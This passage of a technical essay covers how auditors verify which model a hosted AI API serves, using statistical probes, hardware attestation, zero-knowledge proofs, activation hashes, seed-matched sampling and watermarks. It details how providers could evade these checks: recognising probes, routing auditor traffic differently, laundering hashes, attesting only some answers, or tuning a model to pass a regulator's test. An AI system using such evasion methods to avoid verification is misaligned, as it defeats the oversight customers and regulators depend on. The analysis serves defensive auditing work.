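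It is difficult to prove that a model was trained on the probes. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026), which presents a method for detecting training data from a model's answers, acknowledges that black-box evidence alone cannot prove that specific data was used in training. Even proof would not show that the developer did it deliberately, because a developer can collect a published test from the web without noticing.

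Regression testing is the hardest innocent explanation to rule out. A developer may use a public benchmark to check that an update hasn't made the model worse, and adjust the update until the old results return. This deliberately matches the old answers on public probes, so it can leave the same gap between public probes and other prompts as a concealed update. The two differ only in whether the developer wanted to preserve quality or deceive a verifier.

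A gap can also be an artefact if the private probes are reworded versions of the public ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on answers to a plainly worded request for random bits. It identified models from their answers to reworded requests only 50 to 75% of the time, while a classifier trained on the new wording was almost always right. Rewording a probe changes the answers even when the model is the same, so each wording needs its own reference.

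Finding no gap is weaker evidence than finding one, because a provider that recognises the type of probe can treat both sets alike. Tian found that a simple classifier recognised 98% of probes of several common types while mistaking only 1% of real user requests for probes. Disguising the probes can help. Zhang and colleagues asked for random bits inside a made-up line from a device log, and a filter that looked for answers consisting only of bits missed every one. Eight answers were still enough to identify which of five commercial models had produced them.

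Outsiders also can't check a result that depends on secret probes. Xi suggests that auditors publish a hash of their conclusions before the truth is known. A verifier could likewise publish a hash of its private list of probes in advance, then release the list when it retires the probes. Anyone could then confirm that the verifier hadn't picked the probes after seeing the answers.

### How often is a flag right?

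The probability that a flagged endpoint is substituting depends on how common substitution is, as well as on the quality of the test. Let $\pi$ be the share of endpoints that substitute, $\beta$ the test's power and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+(1-\pi)f}$$

*API-TAIL* gives realistic detection and false-alarm rates for a test that counts answers that look improbable under the claimed model. In audits of 200 long answers from Gemma, the test caught every simulated case of 10% substitution, and its highest false-alarm rate at any plain honest endpoint was 6.9%. For Qwen, it caught 69% of the cases, and its highest false-alarm rate was 0.2%.

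Suppose that 50 of 1,000 endpoints send 10% of their requests to another model and the rest make no substitutions. With the Gemma figures, the audit flags all 50 but also about 66 of the other 950, so about 43% of its flags are correct. With the Qwen figures, it misses 15 or 16 of the 50 but wrongly flags only two of the others, so about 95% of its flags are correct.

These false-alarm rates are the highest among the endpoints tested. Eight of the nine plain Gemma endpoints had rates of 0.7% or less, and the average over all nine was 0.9%. The table shows the effects of the false-alarm rate and of the share of endpoints that substitute.

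| Share of endpoints that substitute | Gemma, worst false-alarm rate (6.9%) | Gemma, average false-alarm rate (0.9%) | Qwen, worst false-alarm rate (0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% of flags right | 53% | 78% |
| 5% | 43% | 85% | 95% |
| 45% | 92% | 99% | Over 99% |

The bottom row is roughly the share of shadow-API endpoints that failed fingerprint checks in the CISPA audit. The audit's sample was small and some of the mismatches were doubtful, but the results suggest that a flag on an unofficial reseller should carry more weight than the same flag on a developer's own API.

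The calculation also assumes that honest endpoints resemble the plain ones in the study. The Qwen endpoint with its own system prompt failed almost every audit of long answers. If 50 of the 950 honest endpoints in the example added similar system prompts, the audit would flag nearly all 50, and the share of correct flags would fall from 95% to about 40%.

Repeating the audit removes most false alarms caused by chance. With the Gemma figures, requiring two independent flags would raise the share of flags that are correct from 43% to about 92%. Repetition would clear almost none of the endpoints with their own system prompts, because they would fail again for the same reason. For these endpoints, the verifier has to ask the host about its settings or add those settings to the list of legitimate configurations.

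Even a correct flag shows only that another model answered some of the requests. If the providers of half the 50 endpoints were running A/B tests between versions they count as the same system, half of the correct flags would come from incidental changes. Counting those flags as accusations of substitution would lower the success rate in the Qwen example from 95% to about 47%.

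## What can evidence from inside the provider settle?

A provider knows which weights it loaded, what its system prompt contains and why it changed them. If the provider cooperates, a verifier can get much better evidence of what ran than from the model's answers alone. Evidence of motive has to come from the provider's records and staff.

### How attestation works

Attestation gives a hosted model something close to Git's commit hash. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a current version, which combines a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor with NVIDIA GPUs in a confidential mode. A typical design works as follows:

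1. The provider starts its serving software in the protected environment. The hardware computes a hash of the software, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
2. The software loads the weights and hashes them too.
3. The software creates a signing key that stays inside the environment, and the hardware's signed report ties this key to the measurement.
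4. For each request, the software signs the answer together with the request and the hash of the weights.
5. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the hashes with values that somebody recorded when testing the system.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) writes the signatures in steps 2 and 4 as

$$\sigma_M=\mathrm{Sign}\big(\mathrm{Hash}(\text{weights}),\text{nonce}\big)$$

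$$\sigma_{\text{inf}}=\mathrm{Sign}\big(\mathrm{Hash}(\pi,\sigma_{\text{in}},\sigma_M,\text{output}),\text{nonce}\big)$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ covers the input, $\pi$ is a policy on how the system may use information, and the nonce is a fresh number that stops a provider from reusing an old signature. The software hashes the weights only once, at startup.

The verifier doesn't need to see the weights. Suppose a regulator tests a closed model in March and records the hash of its weights. In June, a customer gets an answer with a valid signature over the same hash. The customer then knows the answer came from the weights the regulator tested, although neither has a copy.

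The protection slows the service by an amount that depends on the load and the software. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an NVIDIA H100 chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 2.9%, and users waited 79 milliseconds for the first token instead of 68. With one request at a time, throughput fell by 15%. On newer B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 1 to 3% with well-configured software and 30 to 40% with standard software. Each instruction to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer, so sending instructions in bundles removes most of the loss. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they did not measure the overhead of attestation itself.

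### What a matching measurement leaves open

A measurement covers only what the provider includes in it. A provider that hashes its weights but not its system prompt can change the prompt without affecting the hash. A Microsoft Azure service covers more. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the service's public policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. But if a policy like this approves two versions of a prompt, a signature that satisfies it may not show which one the provider used.

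Even a complete measurement doesn't reveal what the software does. Suppose the serving software already had a rule that gives known test prompts extra reasoning effort when the auditor recorded the reference hash. The hashes will then match at every later check. To find the rule, the auditor would have to read the code or rely on someone who had.

A provider can also attest only some answers. It could send an auditor signed answers from the genuine model and send everyone else unsigned answers from a cheaper one. Attestation protects customers from this only if they, or the software they use, check the signature on every answer.

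The verifier also has to trust the chip maker. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) says that attestation depends partly on the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. Song adds that this kind of attestation does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so Anthropic, which serves Claude on three companies' chips, could use it for only part of its traffic. Physical attacks are another weakness. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards environments that run very fast but give up resistance to such attacks, which is a particular problem when the provider under suspicion owns the machines. Ristea and Mavroudis also exclude a provider that controls the attestation infrastructure from end to end.

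Attestation is too sensitive for many verifiers, because a routine update to the serving software changes the measurement just as a rewritten safety filter does. The verifier could end up with a long series of unexplained hashes, like the 129 codes that OpenAI returned for `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. Separate hashes for the weights, prompt and serving software would let an auditor ignore a new driver but repeat its tests after a new prompt. An unchanged hash doesn't guarantee good answers either. One of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 produced wrong tokens only at certain batch sizes, so the same software could work on one request and fail on the next.

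Attestation reveals a concealed update, because new weights have a different hash however closely the provider tunes them to reproduce the old answers. The verifier still has to test whether the change matters to its claim, using probes that the provider hasn't prepared for. The verifier also can't tell from the hash whether the provider tuned the model to pass its tests or retrained it in the ordinary way.

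### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A provider can publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights, and later attach to an answer a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced it. The proof doesn't depend on a chip maker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces a prototype called FlashProve. Its proofs are zero-knowledge, so a verifier can check them without seeing the weights.

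*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Song gives a similar figure and specifies that it is relative to the time a server takes to read a text as input, which is much quicker than writing one.

A FlashProve proof also covers less than a customer might assume. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, reports that the proof checks only one token by default, the most likely one to follow a passage of 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes.

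Solberg's own system, Sable, proves every token of a reply, as well as the random draws and the point where the reply ended. On one GPU, it took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of that length. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Solberg intends the current version for open-weight models.

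Both systems prove statements about a version of the model that computes with integers, because ordinary floating-point results vary with the hardware and the batch. In Solberg's test, the integer version's most likely next token differed from the 16-bit original's at 13.7% of positions. Before a provider can use these proofs to show that its configuration stays the same, it has to switch to serving the integer version, so an auditor who had tested the 16-bit model would have to test again.

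Song's design, FlashProve-Next, leaves the serving software alone. The provider commits to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. For each answer, it then proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation were correct to within rounding error. If a share $\sigma$ of the computation is wrong, the chance that $k$ pieces include a wrong one is

$$1-(1-\sigma)^k$$

The default settings guarantee detection only if wrong steps account for at least half of the compute, or if at least half of the tokens break the sampling rule. A provider could take 49% of the tokens in every answer from another model and still pass. It couldn't send whole requests to a cheaper model, because all of the computation for those answers would be wrong. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth means proving takes about 6.6 times as much compute. The method is still slow even on tiny models.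 One proof for Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds of GPU time.

A verifier can reduce the computation spent on proofs by asking for proofs of only a few answers. Guo and colleagues do this in *IMMACULATE* and report a throughput loss below 1%. If a proof takes 80 times as much computation as an answer, proving one answer in 8,000 adds 1% to the provider's computation. If a provider misbehaves on a tenth of its requests, 44 randomly chosen answers have a 99% chance of including a bad one. The verifier has to choose which answers to check after the provider has replied and committed to its computation. Otherwise, the provider could behave well only when it expected a check.

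A provider can help prove how its model behaves without proving which model is running. Estimating a refusal rate to within a margin $g$ normally requires evaluating on the order of $1/g^2$ answers. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a method in which the provider evaluates that many answers and the auditor checks only about $1/g$. For a margin of one percentage point, the auditor would evaluate roughly 100 answers instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors, but might still have to collect all 10,000 prompts. This suits an auditor who cares only whether a certified refusal rate still holds. However, the method assumes that the model doesn't change during the audit, and the result doesn't cover any model the provider serves afterwards.

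### Rechecking answers with a copy of the weights

A verifier that has the weights can use evidence that needs far fewer resources. *TOPLOC* (2025) presents a method in which the provider hashes some of the model's intermediate values, the numbers that pass between its layers, while generating an answer. An ordinary hash would change completely after a rounding error, so TOPLOC uses a locality-sensitive one, which still matches when the values are nearly equal. The verifier runs its own copy of the model over the finished text, which is faster than generating it, and compares the results. The hashes for a 1,000-token answer take up about 8 kilobytes, whereas Solberg reports that a FlashProve proof takes up about 18.8 megabytes. In experiments, TOPLOC detected every unauthorised change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms.

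A match shows that the genuine model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. A provider could generate an answer with a cheaper model and then run the genuine model over it to produce the hashes, which Song calls "laundering".

Token-DiFR, one of two methods in *DiFR* (2025), checks how the provider chose each token. The provider and the verifier use the same random seed, so they should draw the same tokens. In the earlier example, a small change lowered the probability of "Hello" from 72.8% to 71.8%. If the software picks "Hello" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below that probability, two versions with the same seed differ only when the number lands between 0.718 and 0.728, or about once in 100 draws. If honest servers never disagreed, 160 draws would have an 80% chance of exposing the change. A caller without the seed would need about 31,000 responses from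 each version.

Rounding occasionally makes honest servers produce different outputs, and Token-DiFR needs batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to detect misconfigurations reliably. The method adds no data to the answers, but when a batch fails, it can't identify which answers were wrong. The other method, Activation-DiFR, compares intermediate values and needs no shared seed. It can detect minor quantization errors from as few as one token.

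A provider can't defeat these checks by recognising probes, because the verifier can recheck any answer to any customer after the provider has sent it. But the verifier needs the weights and the full input, including any hidden system prompt, and for Token-DiFR it also needs the seed and the sampling method. A customer of a closed model has none of the provider's secrets, as Song points out. The methods would suit a developer checking a company that hosts its model, or a regulator that has obtained a copy of the weights.

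### A watermark in the reasoning summary

Zhang, Sun and colleagues propose a scheme that falls between ordinary API access and full attestation. The provider cooperates during setup, but afterwards the auditor needs only the published text. For each model, the auditor uses a secret key to choose a set of words, then trains an adapter, a small addition to the weights that makes the model use those words more often. The provider switches the adapter on only for the reasoning summary, so the answer carries no watermark.

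To check a summary $s$ of $T$ tokens, the auditor counts how many tokens belong to the secret set and computes

$$Z_m(s)=\frac{C_m(s)-\mu_m(T)}{\sigma_m(T)}$$

where $C_m(s)$ is the count, and $\mu_m(T)$ and $\sigma_m(T)$ are the mean and standard deviation that the auditor expects for that model. Suppose genuine summaries of 200 tokens contain 90 of the secret words on average, with a standard deviation of 7. A summary with 55 of them scores −5, which is strong evidence that something else wrote it.

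The provider must be able to use the adapter without learning the key or copying the adapter's weights, so the auditor might have to host that part of the service. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report reliable detection of models from another family or of another size, but heavy rewriting of the summary weakens the signal. The test also covers only the summary, so a provider that generates the answer and the summary separately could use a cheap model for the answer and the genuine model for the summary.

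The table applies each kind of evidence to three events: a move to new chips, the use of a cheaper model for some requests, and a concealed update made by retraining.

| Evidence | New chips, same weights | Cheaper model for some requests | Concealed update by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Probably a new measurement, although the change may be harmless | A different measurement, or no valid signature, on those answers | A new hash of the weights, however similar the answers |
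| Zero-knowledge proof | No alarm | No valid proof for those answers | No valid proof without a new public commitment |
| Hashes of intermediate values | No alarm | A mismatch on those answers, unless the provider launders them | A mismatch if the verifier still has the old weights |
| Seed-matched tokens | Occasional mismatches within the normal range | A mismatch if the batch contains enough of those answers | A mismatch if retraining changes enough of the draws |
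| Watermarked summary | No alarm expected | A low score if the cheaper model also writes the summary | Outside the test's scope, since family and size stay the same |

### Evidence of motive

If two hosts run the same 8-bit weights on the same software, measurements of them match, even if only one host chose 8 bits to get past an auditor's test. An investigator needs records or testimony to tell them apart.

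An auditor could start with the change log, which can show when a change took effect, who approved it, what reason they gave and which tests they ran first. Such records can clear a provider as well as incriminate it. Anthropic attributes its misrouting in 2025 to a bug, not a decision to ration computing power, but outsiders have only the company's account. An auditor would want the original entries, kept in a form that nobody could edit without detection.

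Code that treats tests differently from other requests is stronger evidence of evasion. An investigator might find an auditor's prompts listed in the routing software, a condition that checks for the auditor's account, or a training file that pairs known probes with the old model's answers. A list of audit prompts proves little by itself, because the provider may use it only for regression tests, which run before release and don't affect live traffic. A rule in the live router, however, changes what the auditor receives. An investigator with access to the router can test for such a rule by removing the account name from a request, or rewording a known prompt, and checking whether the request goes to a different model.

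The training file is harder to interpret, since a developer might train on old answers to preserve quality. Internal messages may be the only useful evidence of the purpose. For example, an engineer might ask colleagues to keep training until the regulator's test no longer detects the new model. Few verifiers can obtain such messages. A large customer may be able to negotiate a right to inspect records, and courts and some regulators can demand them. Otherwise, the provider or an employee must choose to disclose them.

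In the Volkswagen emissions case, outside tests established that the cars behaved differently on the road, but evidence that this was deliberate came from inside the company. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that two Volkswagen diesel models emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than expected. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 18, 2015, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions and recalled cars in December 2014, but California's regulator retested them and found little improvement. Volkswagen admitted to using test-detecting software only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation. The software recognised an official test from signs such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure, and ran the full emissions controls only then.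 In its 2017 plea agreement with the US Justice Department, Volkswagen accepted that employees had designed the software to cheat the tests because the engines could not otherwise meet US limits, and that some had later destroyed documents. Comparing software hashes would not have exposed the scheme, because the cars already contained the software when regulators certified them.
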